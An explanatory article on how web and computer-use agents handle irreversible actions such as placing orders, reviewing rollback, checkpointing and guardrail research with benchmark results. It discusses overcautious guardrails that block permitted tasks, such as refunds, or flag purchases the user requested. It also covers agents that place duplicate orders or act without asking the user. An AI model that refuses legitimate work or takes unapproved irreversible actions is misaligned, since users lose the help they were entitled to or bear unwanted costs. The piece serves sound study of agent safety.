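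He also counted committing a transaction as a real action, which helps explain why the kettle order looks different from the shop's side and the agent's. While the shop's server is creating the order, its database can still discard the new record, for example if the payment fails. Once the database commits the transaction, any correction needs another transaction. The agent can't use the brief period before the commit, because it sends only one request and the shop controls when the transaction commits.

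Gray's rule was to defer real actions by first writing them to a log and carrying them out only when the transaction commits. A web agent that followed this rule would compare the kettles, check the quantity and total, and press "Place order" last. It would be more likely to notice the second kettle before ordering, but the rule would not help if it noticed afterward.

### What a system must record before it sends a message

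Deferring the order does not help if the agent crashes just after placing it and restarts from a checkpoint with no record of the purchase. Researchers who study distributed systems, in which programs work together by exchanging messages, call this the output commit problem.

Elnozahy and colleagues start from the rule that if one program's state shows it has received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent the message. A web agent breaks this rule if it goes back to the basket page while the shop still has the order, because the agent's state no longer shows that it sent the order. Within a single distributed system, the remedy is to roll back the receiver too, along with any program that has since received messages from it. In the worst case, one rollback forces another until every program is back at the beginning, which researchers call the domino effect. Applying this remedy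 to the kettle order would mean rolling back the shop, the bank, the warehouse and the courier because one customer's agent had crashed.

The survey therefore treats everything beyond the system as an "outside world process" that cannot roll back. A printer cannot take a printed letter off the page, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Before sending a message to the outside world, the system must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later.

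Strom and Yemini, whom the survey credits with describing the problem in 1985, worked out a way to meet this condition without stopping to save after every step. They set it out in full in a patent filed that year, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. Each part of the system numbers its incoming messages and writes them to storage that survives a crash, but it can start working on a message before the writing is complete. Every message also carries a list of the latest inputs on which it depends. If $D_i$ is the number of the latest such input at part $i$, and $L_i$ is the number up to which part $i$ has safely logged its inputs, the system may send a message outside only when

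$$
L_i \geq D_i \quad \text{for every part } i .
$$

In the patent's example, a message to a printer depends on the sixth input of one part of the system and the third input of another. The second part has logged its third input, but the first has not yet logged its sixth, so the system holds the message. If it printed the page now and the first part then crashed, the sixth input could be lost, and the page would depend on an input that the recovered system had no record of.

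For the kettle purchase, the agent software would need to save the user's request, the basket page and the model's decision to order before it let the browser send anything. Elnozahy and colleagues add that the system should save incoming messages before acting on them, because the outside world may not be able to send them again. Here, those messages include the shop's reply with the order number. *Always-On Agents* sets out a similar requirement for the sake of accountability. It gives a partly completed purchase as an example of what an agent system must be able to trace, and says that outside commitments must remain linked to the internal state that authorised them.

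The theory fits language-model agents imperfectly because Strom and Yemini assumed that each part of the system would produce the same messages if it received the same inputs again, which a language model may not do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a restored agent can write a slightly different request, which the server then treats as a new one. The software therefore has to save the exact request rather than rely on the model to reproduce it.

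A more basic mismatch is that the theory deals with crashes. After a crash, the system should continue from a state that includes the message it sent, but a user who finds two kettles on the order wants to return to a state before the message. Solving the output commit problem ensures that the agent still knows about the order, but does not cancel it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares several recovery systems built for agents in 2026 and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

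A shop, though, can help with recovery in ways the theory leaves out. It keeps records that an agent can consult, and it may agree to cancel, whereas the outside world process in the survey keeps no state and takes no part in recovery. Strom and Yemini allowed for a more capable receiver, such as a database that starts work on a message but waits for a final signal to commit or abort. The system can send messages to such a database early, because the database can still drop the work. A shop that reserved a kettle and waited for the buyer's confirmation would protect the agent in much the same way.

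### Where control ends

Some changes on websites are easy to undo. Before the agent placed its order, the basket with two kettles was probably already stored on the shop's server, but the agent could still have quickly changed the quantity to one. The shop lets buyers edit their baskets, and the warehouse does not act on a basket. Similarly, a user can rewrite or delete a draft email on a mail provider's server until it is sent.

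An edit to a public wiki is a harder case, because someone else owns the server and strangers can read the change at once. It is still easy to reverse, since a wiki typically keeps every earlier version of a page and lets users restore one. Gray described database designs that work in a similar way, adding each new value with a timestamp and never overwriting the old one. But he noted that it was unclear how such a system could treat an action on a real device, such as moving the rods of a nuclear reactor, as one more version of a record. Similarly, a shop could keep every version of its order table, but restoring an earlier one would not bring back a parcel already with the courier. The wiki has a milder form of the same limit, because restoring a page does not change what people have already read.

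How long a change lasts is also a poor guide to whether an agent can undo it. Dihan and colleagues class cookies, other data stored by the browser, and data on the server as persistent state, and they list logging out as an action that permanently alters the environment. This caution makes sense for an agent that needs to return to earlier pages, since any of these changes may prevent it from doing so. But the agent's operator can save and restore the browser's data, and an agent that has the password can usually log in again, while neither of these steps undoes a submitted order.

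Code agents lose control of their changes in the same way when the changes leave the project, for example through a pushed commit or a deployment. If an agent publishes a software library, the owner can withdraw the release, but other developers may have already built it into their own products.

Whether a submitted web order can be restored depends on who controls the shop. WebArena, one of the two benchmarks on which Dihan and colleagues tested their system, consists of working copies of websites, including a shop, that researchers run on their own machines. If an agent orders two kettles there, the researchers can reset the server, which removes the order and restores the stock. The agent orders just as it would in a real shop, but no bank, warehouse or courier receives anything, and the researchers own the only database involved. A developer who relies on such resets in testing will need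 another way to undo mistakes before the agent shops with real money.

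## Returning to an earlier page during a web task

Most wrong turns in a web task happen well before the agent places an order. The agent may open the wrong category, or filter a list until nothing suitable remains, and then have to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier page or state to try another path. Backtracking is safe if the steps in between made no lasting changes, but the agent has to judge that from what it sees in the browser.

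### Why going back helps

A web agent that only moves forward commits to one action on each page. If it chose correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of ten steps right only about 60% of the time. Backtracking lets it retry the step that went wrong and keep the correct steps before it.

Sometimes the agent also has to try a path to find out whether it is any good. Suppose a user wants a desk lamp by Friday. The shop may show a delivery date only after the agent opens a lamp's page, chooses a colour and enters a postcode. If the date is too late, the agent has to go back and look at another lamp.

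Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, turned this trial and error into a search through a tree, in which each node is a state of the website and each branch is an action. Their best-first search always continues from the most promising state found so far:

1. The language model judges the current state twenty times, as a finished task (1), a task on its way to success (0.5) or a failure (0). The system averages the answers.
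2. The model proposes next actions, and the system keeps the five most frequent.
3. The system carries out each of these actions and adds the resulting states to a queue.
4. It takes the most promising state from the queue, returns to it and starts again from step 1.

The search stops when a state scores high enough or the system has examined twenty states. The agent then goes to the best state it found.

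Search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. The success rate also rose with the amount of searching. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it could examine five states at a time, and 37.0% when it could examine twenty.

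### Resetting the site and replaying every action

Step 4 is the hard part on a real website. Koh and colleagues did not rely on the browser's back button, because it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Instead, their system stored the sequence of actions leading to each state. To go back, it reset the test environment and repeated the whole sequence. In the lamp example, returning to the page with the delivery date would take a reset and four actions: search for lamps, open the lamp's page, choose the colour and type the postcode.

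This works on a test site, which researchers can reset. Koh and colleagues' formal model also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is roughly true of a site that nobody else is using. In a live shop, prices and stock change while the agent searches, and the agent's operator cannot reset the server. If the agent replays a path that includes "Add to basket" without a reset, every return to the page puts another lamp in the basket.

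The search is also dangerous in a live shop because it tests each action by carrying it out. It would press "Place order" just to evaluate the next page. A search on real websites must leave out destructive actions, and Koh and colleagues give placing an order as an example. They suggest using a classifier that recognises such actions, hand-written rules for particular sites, or a model that simulates the result without acting on the site.

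A simpler alternative to tree search is for the agent to make several complete attempts and the system to keep the best one. On the same 200 tasks, this method's success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. In a live shop, an agent that made seven complete attempts could place seven orders.

### Reloading a stored address

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, found a way to go back on live websites without a reset. Their system, which later papers call WebRollback, follows a single path and leaves it only when the model judges that something has gone wrong. After every action, it does the following:

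1. In a critique step, the model examines the new page and decides whether to continue or go back.
2. If the answer is to go back, the model receives a list of all earlier states and chooses one, which may be several steps back.
3. The browser loads the web address (URL) stored for that state, and the system deletes the later steps from its record of the path.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a one-way agent, which had only an ordinary "go back" action, and with best-first search. They tested all three on two benchmarks that use real websites, Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager, with at most 16 steps per task. GPT-4o graded the results. The table shows the share of tasks completed in full, averaged over three runs.

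| Strategy | Mind2Web-Live, Llama-3.3-70B | WebVoyager, Llama-3.3-70B | Mind2Web-Live, Qwen2.5-72B | WebVoyager, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 20.9% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 49.6% |
| Best-first | 21.2% | 39.8% | 23.8% | 48.0% |
| WebRollback | 24.1% | 44.3% | 27.4% | 51.9% |

With Llama on WebVoyager, WebRollback scored about six percentage points higher than the one-way agent. That gain is fairly convincing, because the reported spread across runs was under two points for both. The gain with Llama on Mind2Web-Live is less convincing, because it was about three points and the one-way agent's results had a spread of 3.6. WebRollback scored higher in all four comparisons, and again with two smaller models that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task, so it probably does improve on the one-way agent.

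WebRollback also went back less often than best-first search. With Llama on Mind2Web-Live, it switched to another state 5.0 times per task, against 8.1 for best-first search. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page on the way to the goal often doesn't look useful, so best-first search leaves it for one that looks better. However, best-first search scored slightly higher on partial credit with both models on Mind2Web-Live.

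A stored address records little of a page's state. In their tests with closed browser tabs, Waghmare and Sufi also opened the same address afresh. All three browsers lost any text that the page had not saved, as well as a draft in session storage, which the browser keeps for a single tab. The full text returned only when the page had saved it in longer-lasting local storage after every change. In the lamp example, reloading the address would probably bring back the lamp's page but not the postcode, which the agent would have to retype.

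Reloading an earlier address, like pressing the back button, leaves a submitted order in place. Zhang and colleagues note in their limitations that their method is simple URL redirection and that irreversible changes can make going back much harder or impossible. The system also deletes the later steps, including the order, from its record of the path, so the agent might place the order again.

### How WebOperator chooses its next step

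WebOperator, a system by Dihan and colleagues, is designed to search real websites without assuming that every action can be reversed. It distinguishes the persistent state described in the previous section, such as cookies and server data, from temporary state, which includes the current page content, scroll position and open tabs. It classifies actions as destructive if they change persistent state, and as safe if they change only temporary state or move to another page.

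The word "destructive" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. Saving a new delivery address counts as destructive, even though the agent can change it back.

At each new page, the model receives up to three versions of the prompt, with different amounts of history and different examples from past tasks, and proposes an action for each. The system rejects impossible actions, such as a click on a disabled button. It scores the remaining actions before carrying any of them out, which avoids the problem of placing an order to see what happens, and then merges duplicates and adds up their scores. For scoring, the model first writes a checklist of $L$ subgoals for the task and later estimates how far the proposed action would advance each one. In simplified form, the score is

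$$
r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\Big),
$$

where $P_l(\text{yes})$ is the model's probability that subgoal $l$ is complete and $P_l(\text{in progress})$ its probability that the subgoal is partly complete. Suppose the lamp task has four subgoals. If the model is certain that one is complete, one is in progress and two have not begun, the score is $(1 + 0.5)/4$, or 0.375.

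WebOperator normally tries safe actions first and defers destructive ones. According to the published pseudocode, it stops deferring them once the queue exceeds its size limit or contains more than one destructive action. It has no user approval step, so if it selects "Place order", it clicks the button without asking the user.

### Checkpoints and a trial run in a second tab

If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the agent has to go back there. WebOperator looks for the nearest checkpoint on the way to that page. Here a checkpoint is a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. The system has a stored description of the page for comparison, but it has to load the page itself from the server again.

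If the target page is $n$ steps from the start and its nearest checkpoint is $k$ steps from the start, resetting and replaying takes $n$ actions, while WebOperator loads the checkpoint's address and repeats $n-k$ actions. The page with the delivery date is not a checkpoint, because a refresh clears the postcode. To return to it, the agent loads the lamp's page, which is a checkpoint two steps from the start, and repeats two actions, choosing the colour and typing the postcode.

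WebOperator first tries this in a new browser tab:

1. It opens the checkpoint's address in the new tab.
2. It repeats the stored actions one at a time and compares the page with the stored description along the way.
3. If every comparison succeeds, it closes the old tabs and continues in the new one.
4. If any comparison fails, it closes the new tab, returns to the old one and drops the chosen action from the queue.

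WebOperator compares accessibility trees, the structured lists of page elements that browsers provide for screen readers, and focuses on the element that the next action needs. That element must still have the same identifier, role, label and value, and its surroundings in the tree must match. WebOperator doesn't require the whole page to be identical because nearly every comparison would then fail on a site with changing adverts or recommendations. In the lamp example, a new advert elsewhere on the page might not matter, but the attempt would fail if the postcode field had disappeared.

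### Spotting a lasting change, before and after

Replaying a path is safe only if it contains no destructive actions, so WebOperator needs to recognise them. It checks for them using simple rules before an action and another rule afterwards.

Before a click, the system checks whether the element is a button. It treats links and other non-button elements as safe, along with buttons that open a pop-up or have labels such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". It treats any other enabled button as potentially destructive. It does the same for pressing Enter in a text field, because this often submits a form. If the user is not logged in, the system treats every action as safe.

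After the action, WebOperator checks the HTTP requests the browser sent. Each request has a method that indicates its purpose. GET normally fetches something, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally send or change something. If the action caused a request with any of the last four methods, WebOperator treats the action as destructive.

It then rules out returning to any earlier page by marking all previous states as invalid, emptying the queue and making the current page the root of a new search tree. After the lamp order, the search would continue from the confirmation page. This keeps the agent from replaying a path through the order button, but it does not cancel the order.

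Dihan and colleagues report that only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive. No person checked which actions had really changed something, so the figure measures how often the request rule agreed with the button rules. A false alarm matters relatively little at this stage because the system only postpones the action. Many false alarms probably come from searches, since typing a query and pressing Enter raises the flag while clicking a "Search" button does not.

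### What the search adds to the success rate

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps. Earlier tree-search agents using the same model solved between 19.2% and 37.2%, according to figures Dihan and colleagues took from the original papers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what agents can do now.

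About 40% of the successful tasks included at least one return to an earlier page, and fewer than 3% included five or more. The agent often backtracked, but these figures don't show how many of those tasks would have failed without it. A test on 155 WebArena tasks, in which Dihan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, gives better evidence of that. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

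| Version of the agent | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action at a time | 47.7% | 74 |
| With impossible actions filtered out | 53.5% | 83 |
| With several varied proposals per step | 54.8% | 85 |
| With plain tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| With handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 51.6% | 80 |
| With rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% | 91 |
| With trial runs in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

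With plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer tasks. Four of these were on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, where posts and votes remain after the agent returns to an earlier page. Handling destructive actions and adding checkpoints made up for those four tasks. But with these changes, the agent also solved four fewer tasks on the map site, which is read-only and so has no destructive actions. That loss may come from the checkpoints, false alarms about destructive actions, or chance.

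The biggest gain in the search part was eleven tasks, and it came with the rules for choosing the next action. These rules favour safe actions, postpone destructive ones and control when the agent may declare the task finished. The test doesn't separate the effects of these rules, but it suggests that trying actions in a sensible order matters more than being able to go back reliably.

With trial runs in a second tab, the agent solved only two more tasks overall. It solved two more each on the Reddit copy and the store management site, but two fewer on the shopping site. The table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, and a difference of two tasks out of 155 could easily be chance. The full system solved eight more tasks than the best version without search, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

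Much of WebOperator's lead over the earlier search agents probably has little to do with backtracking. The basic agent already solved 47.7% of the smaller set, and filtering out impossible actions raised that to 53.5% without any search.

The test on live websites provides little evidence about shopping. WebOperator solved 63.6% of 129 WebVoyager tasks, against 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Only one of these tasks was on Amazon and two were on Booking.com, and both agents solved all three. None of the success rates accounts for unwanted changes that an agent left on a site.

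### Where the rules go wrong

The HTTP method is a convention that a website's programmers can ignore. A GET request can change data, and a POST request may change nothing or make a change that is easy to reverse. The table applies WebOperator's published rules to some common cases.

| Action | Rules before the action | Rule after the action | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "Place order" while logged in | Destructive | Destructive (POST) | Undo depends on the shop |
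| Pressing "Place order" as a guest | Safe | Destructive (POST) | Undo depends on the shop |
| Pressing "Add to basket" while logged in | Destructive | Destructive (POST) | The agent can remove the item |
| Applying a product filter that the site sends by POST | Destructive | Destructive (POST) | Nothing lasting has changed |
| Clicking a link that logs the user out | Safe | Safe (GET) | The login is gone |
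| Clicking a link that ends a subscription at once | Safe | Safe (GET) | Undo depends on the company |

Guest orders are the most worrying case for a shopping agent. Many shops sell to people without an account, and during a guest checkout the rules would treat "Place order" as a safe click. The system would not postpone the click, and the request rule would report the mistake only after the order had gone through.

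Dihan and colleagues list logging out among the actions that permanently alter the environment, but many sites offer it as a plain link, which passes both tests. After a logout, the search would keep trying to return to pages that require a login. Those attempts should fail at the comparison step, so the main harm would be wasted time.

Harmless POST requests cause the opposite problem. Many sites use them to report clicks to a statistics service. If WebOperator counts such a request, an ordinary click ends the search tree and the agent can no longer backtrack to good pages. "Add to basket" has a similar effect: after putting one lamp in the basket, the agent can't backtrack to the page of another lamp. It can still find that page by searching the shop again, but this uses more of its steps.

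The request method can at best show whether an action changed something on the server, not whether the agent can undo it. For example, "Add to basket" and "Place order" use the same method, but the agent can undo only the first.

### Two tabs, one account

Opening a new tab gives the agent a fresh copy of the page but does not create a separate copy of the shop. Tabs in the same browser normally share cookies, including the one that keeps the user logged in. Dihan and colleagues count this as an advantage when the system opens a tab to check an address, because the tab keeps the user's session and login. In a trial replay, the shared cookies mean both tabs act for the same customer on the same server.

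Suppose a shop's "Add to basket" link sends a GET request. WebOperator would class the click as safe and keep it in the path. The agent adds one lamp, looks at another shop page and decides to return to the page it reached after adding the lamp. The system replays the path in a second tab and clicks the link again. The basket on the server now contains two lamps, but the old tab may still show one because it hasn't been refreshed.

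If the comparison detects the difference, the system would close the second tab and treat the attempt as abandoned. But the extra lamp would stay in the basket, because closing a tab doesn't undo requests the browser has already sent. The comparison might also fail to detect the difference, because it mainly covers the element for the next action and its surroundings in the tree, and a basket counter deep inside the page header could fall outside that area.

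Dihan and colleagues write that the trial replay is a reliable backup when the rules fail to recognise a destructive action. The replay does keep the agent from continuing on a page that has visibly changed, but it does not protect the server. If the missed action is part of the path, the replay repeats it.

Replaying the steps in a separate browser profile with no login would keep the trial away from the user's basket, but the profile would lack the user's saved addresses, orders and prices, so the replay might reach a different page. A realistic trial of a purchase needs a copy of the shop with its own database, like the one in WebArena, and only the shop can provide that copy.

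### What systems from 2026 have changed

Several newer agents still go back by loading a stored URL. *See and Remember* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information by following links. It adds a URL to a stack each time it follows a link, and returns to the last one if the new page is missing or obviously irrelevant. This suits a task that consists only of reading. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) uses a more elaborate plan, a tree that separates steps that must all succeed from alternatives where one success is enough. It also restores the browser to a stored URL before trying the next alternative. If an earlier alternative had submitted a form, the next one would start from a page that looked unchanged, although the submission would still be in effect on the site.

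In *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) present TESSARA, which writes test scripts for websites. To return to an earlier state, TESSARA instead reverses what it did on the page, for example by closing a dialog, clearing a field or resetting a filter. Zhai and colleagues required a single inverse action, but here an action is reversible if a limited sequence of such steps leads back to an equivalent state, in which the page looks and works as before and no lasting side effects remain. Scrolling, opening menus and filling in a form before submitting it count as reversible, but submitting the form, sending a message, paying and deleting permanently do not. When repeated attempts to repair a step fail, TESSARA goes back one step at a time. If it meets an irreversible action, it stops going back and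 makes a new plan for the whole task.

Dhulipala and colleagues' definition is stricter than WebOperator's refresh test because it rules out lasting side effects as well as visible differences. But TESSARA cannot inspect the server, so it too can only guess from the type of element whether an action has such effects. Its rule for forms fails on sites that save every change as the user types, where clearing a field may overwrite the stored text. Its default for submitted forms, like WebOperator's, is too cautious for search boxes, where submitting usually just brings up a list of results.

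Going back can fail even when no seller is involved. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) reports tests on desktop tasks, in which the agent backtracks by taking ordinary actions in the programs it is using. The agent tried to go back in 35.8% of tasks and reached a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, after 2.72 steps on average. In tasks that used Chrome, more than 80% of attempts succeeded, possibly because a browser shows changes of state more clearly.

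Other work uses backtracking where a reset is still possible. *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) describes a crawler that maps a website to produce training tasks for web agents. It follows one branch until it finds nothing new, restores the earlier context and tries the next branch. On WebArena's copies of five sites, it recorded 559 distinct states and 794 transitions between them. Trying every button is reasonable on these copies but would be reckless in a real shop with a saved payment card.

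*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of the newer systems, designed for agents in general. The system can save the agent's whole local environment, return to it, or split it into several branches so that the agent can try alternatives in parallel. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored fifteen times as high as one that could not. Such a game suits search well because no outside party has acted on the failed attempts.

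These saved points do not cover outside services, so Guo and colleagues have Planarian record a compensating action for each supported request, which it can run later. A request is supported only if it passes through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and outside services, and someone has already worked out how to reverse it. Planarian would have no such record for an order that the agent places by clicking through a shop's ordinary web pages.

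## Recognising irreversible steps and asking the user first

An agent that cannot take back an order can still stop before placing it and ask the user. To do this, the system has to detect that the next click can't be undone. WebOperator's button rules detect such clicks only roughly. Other researchers have tried labelling an action's risk, comparing the action with the user's request, predicting its result, and looking up whether anything can undo it.

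Judging any of these methods requires both its recall and its false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of risky or mistaken actions that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless or correct actions that it flags. A system that flagged every click would have perfect recall, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

### Labelling the risk of each click

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites and had trained annotators give each one of three labels.

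| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Nothing lasting changes | Following a link, typing a review without posting it |
| LOW | A minor, reversible change that affects only this user | Adding an item to the basket, logging out |
| HIGH | A significant or irreversible change, or one with legal, financial or ethical risks or effects on others | Posting a public review, sending an email, booking a test drive |

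The HIGH label also covers some reversible actions, such as posting a review, which many sites let people delete. Annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, so some labels record what a trained person expected to happen.

The classifier is a language model that takes the current page, the proposed action and the label definitions as input, and outputs one label. The page can be given as a screenshot with a box around the target element, or as an accessibility tree. The user chooses whether the agent pauses at LOW or only at HIGH. When it pauses, the user can approve, reject or change the action.

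Models without special training did badly. The best of them, GPT-4o, chose the right label 57.5% of the time on average. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions and tested it on the rest.

| Test actions | HIGH recall before training | HIGH recall after training | Correct labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 new actions on familiar websites | 20.2% | 83.2% | 86.7% |
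| 650 actions on new websites of familiar kinds | 21.1% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| 143 actions on rarely visited websites | 14.0% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| 1,669 actions on social and entertainment sites, with none in training | 22.3% | 66.8% | 75.2% |

Training helped a lot, but the model still missed a third of the HIGH actions on types of site it had not seen in training. Zheng and colleagues want recall close to 100%, because a model with 95% recall would still miss one risky action in twenty. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

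According to the published scores, the trained model labelled between 87% and 92% of the LOW actions correctly, so it labelled at most about one in eight of them HIGH. Many of its false alarms came partway through a serious task. It labelled ordinary steps in a passport application HIGH, although only the final "Submit" button sends the application. It made the same mistake with "Checkout" buttons, which often just open the next page.

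A risk label doesn't show whether an action is what the user wanted. "Place order" should be labelled HIGH whether the basket holds the one kettle the user asked for or two. The system can use the label to decide when to check an order, but something other than the label has to determine whether the order is correct.

### Comparing the purchase with the request

An earlier system, InferAct, does check the order. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, start from a short, hand-written list of critical actions. In their shopping test, the list contains only "Buy Now". When the agent is about to click it, InferAct does the following:

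1. A language model reads the agent's steps so far, without the user's request, and infers what the agent seems to be trying to buy.
2. The model then compares this inferred task with the real request and judges whether completing the first would also fulfil the second.
3. If the answer is no, the system alerts the user, who decides and can tell the agent what to correct.

The comparison in step 2 allows a purchase to be more specific than the request, but not less. For example, a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but not every vanity bench fulfils a request for a grey one with metal legs. In one test, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent chose custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the mismatch, but the other methods tested did not.

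The shopping test used WebShop, a simulated shop. An agent running on GPT-4 Turbo completed 272 purchases, and 182 of them were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the totals and scores that Fang and colleagues published for checkers running on Llama-3-70B.

| Method | Wrong purchases caught, of 182 | Right purchases flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly whether the agent's steps were correct | 8 | 3 |
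| InferAct with a true-or-false answer | 165 | 65 |
| InferAct with a probability and a tuned threshold | 149 | 53 |

When asked directly, the model approved almost everything. When it first inferred the agent's task, recall rose to 82% with the tuned threshold, but the false-alarm rate also rose, to 59%. The user would still have found most alerts worthwhile, since about three in four concerned a wrong purchase. That share is high largely because this agent bought the wrong thing two times out of three.

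### Predicting what the action will do

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a guardrail could avoid the "Checkout" mistake if it had a better model of how websites react. Several newer systems use a world model for this, here a language model that describes in words what will happen after an action.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phones. The world model receives a screenshot and the proposed action, and returns a description of the next screen, a label of safe or unsafe, and a short reason. If the label is unsafe, the system ends the task without asking the user.

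One of SeerGuard's training examples shows that a correct prediction of the next screen can still come with a wrong safety label. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent clicks the checkout button. The example gives the payment page as the next screen, which is plausible, but labels the click unsafe as unauthorised spending, even though the user asked for the purchase. By WebGuard's standard this is a false alarm, because the agent has not bought anything yet.

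SeerGuard raised the combined safety and usefulness score of an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.191 to 0.596 on MobileSafetyBench, a set of phone tasks. The combined score doesn't show how many harmless tasks SeerGuard stopped.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the next screen and, separately, the proposed action's longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can remove later. The model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the agent's recent steps and a set of written safety rules. If the predicted results break the rules badly enough, the agent has to propose something else. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running, which solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

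Chen and colleagues report that agents using SafePred behaved safely in more than 97.6% of cases on each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly cover hidden malicious instructions and agents that misbehave, so they don't show how well the method would catch an accidental mistake in a shopping basket.

A later study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined whether such predictions cause the gains. It compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The table gives results for digital office-type workflows, on scales from 0 to 100.

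| Model | Safety without predictions | Safety with required check | Completion without predictions | Completion with required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The required check raised the safety score for all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. The check also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes and that providers charge for). On simulated household tasks, its effect on safety was mixed. Optional predictions had little effect. On the digital workflows, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of tasks, and two of the four models scored lower for safety than with no predictions.

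When Zhao and colleagues then reversed the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 90.1, higher than with the real predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done also breaks few rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail detects danger.

Several models also recognised far fewer risky steps when they had to predict more than one action ahead. A check just before "Place order" mostly requires predicting the next step, which is what these models predict best. Choosing a non-refundable fare is harder to judge, because the user loses nothing until the agent pays, perhaps five pages later.

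### Looking up whether anything can undo the action

*POLAR* uses notes written in advance instead of a model's judgement at the moment of decision. For each tool that changes something, a person notes whether another tool can reverse the change, under what conditions and with what loss. The program then searches these notes for a way to undo the action and gives the action a score between 0 and 1.

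An exact inverse scores close to 1. An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or that has an effect on an outside party, scores 0. Where an action can only be compensated for, the score is

$$
\phi = w\,(1-\ell),
$$

where $w$ is the author's confidence in the note and $\ell$ is a weight for the loss, such as a cancellation fee. Suppose the notes for a hotel booking give a confidence of 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.10. The score is 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. With a loss weight of 0.30, the score would be 0.665 and the program would block the booking. If the agent proposes several steps together, the lowest score counts, so one irreversible step is enough to block them all.

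The test used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each. *POLAR* raised the average task score in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. With the model Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the airline but fell from 0.21 to 0.11 for the shop.

In the shop, the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations of pending orders. These actions are hard to reverse, since a shop may not reinstate a cancelled order at the old price, but they are also how a customer corrects a mistaken purchase. A guardrail based only on reversibility can therefore stop the agent from undoing its own error.

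Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so *POLAR* reports neither recall nor a false-alarm rate. In the airline tests, a variant with no usable notes on how to undo actions blocked nearly every change and improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. As with the reversed predictions, much of the benefit may come from simply refusing to act.

Instead of blocking an action, the program can ask the user. It first searches the user's last few messages for a word such as "yes" or "okay" and treats it as consent, so a user who has just written "okay" about a delivery date could approve a payment by mistake. *POLAR* gives no comparative results for this option because the archived average scores conflict with the table first submitted and the detailed run records are missing.

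To use the method on ordinary websites, someone would have to match each shop's buttons to the right notes and keep those matches up to date, because the notes describe named tools, while a web agent clicks buttons.

### What shopping agents ask before they buy

Commercial agents also rely on confirmation. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it promised that the agent would ask the user before buying anything, sending an email or taking other "actions with real-world consequences". OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, and let the user take over the browser at any time. These details come from *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, an article that AARP, an American organisation for older people, published for its members.

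The writer had tried using Operator, the agent's predecessor, to shop for a laptop, family flights and groceries. It chose the items and then waited for his permission, login and payment details. It told him that the shop had run out of the ice cream he wanted, and asked whether it could replace a brand of plant-based hot dogs.

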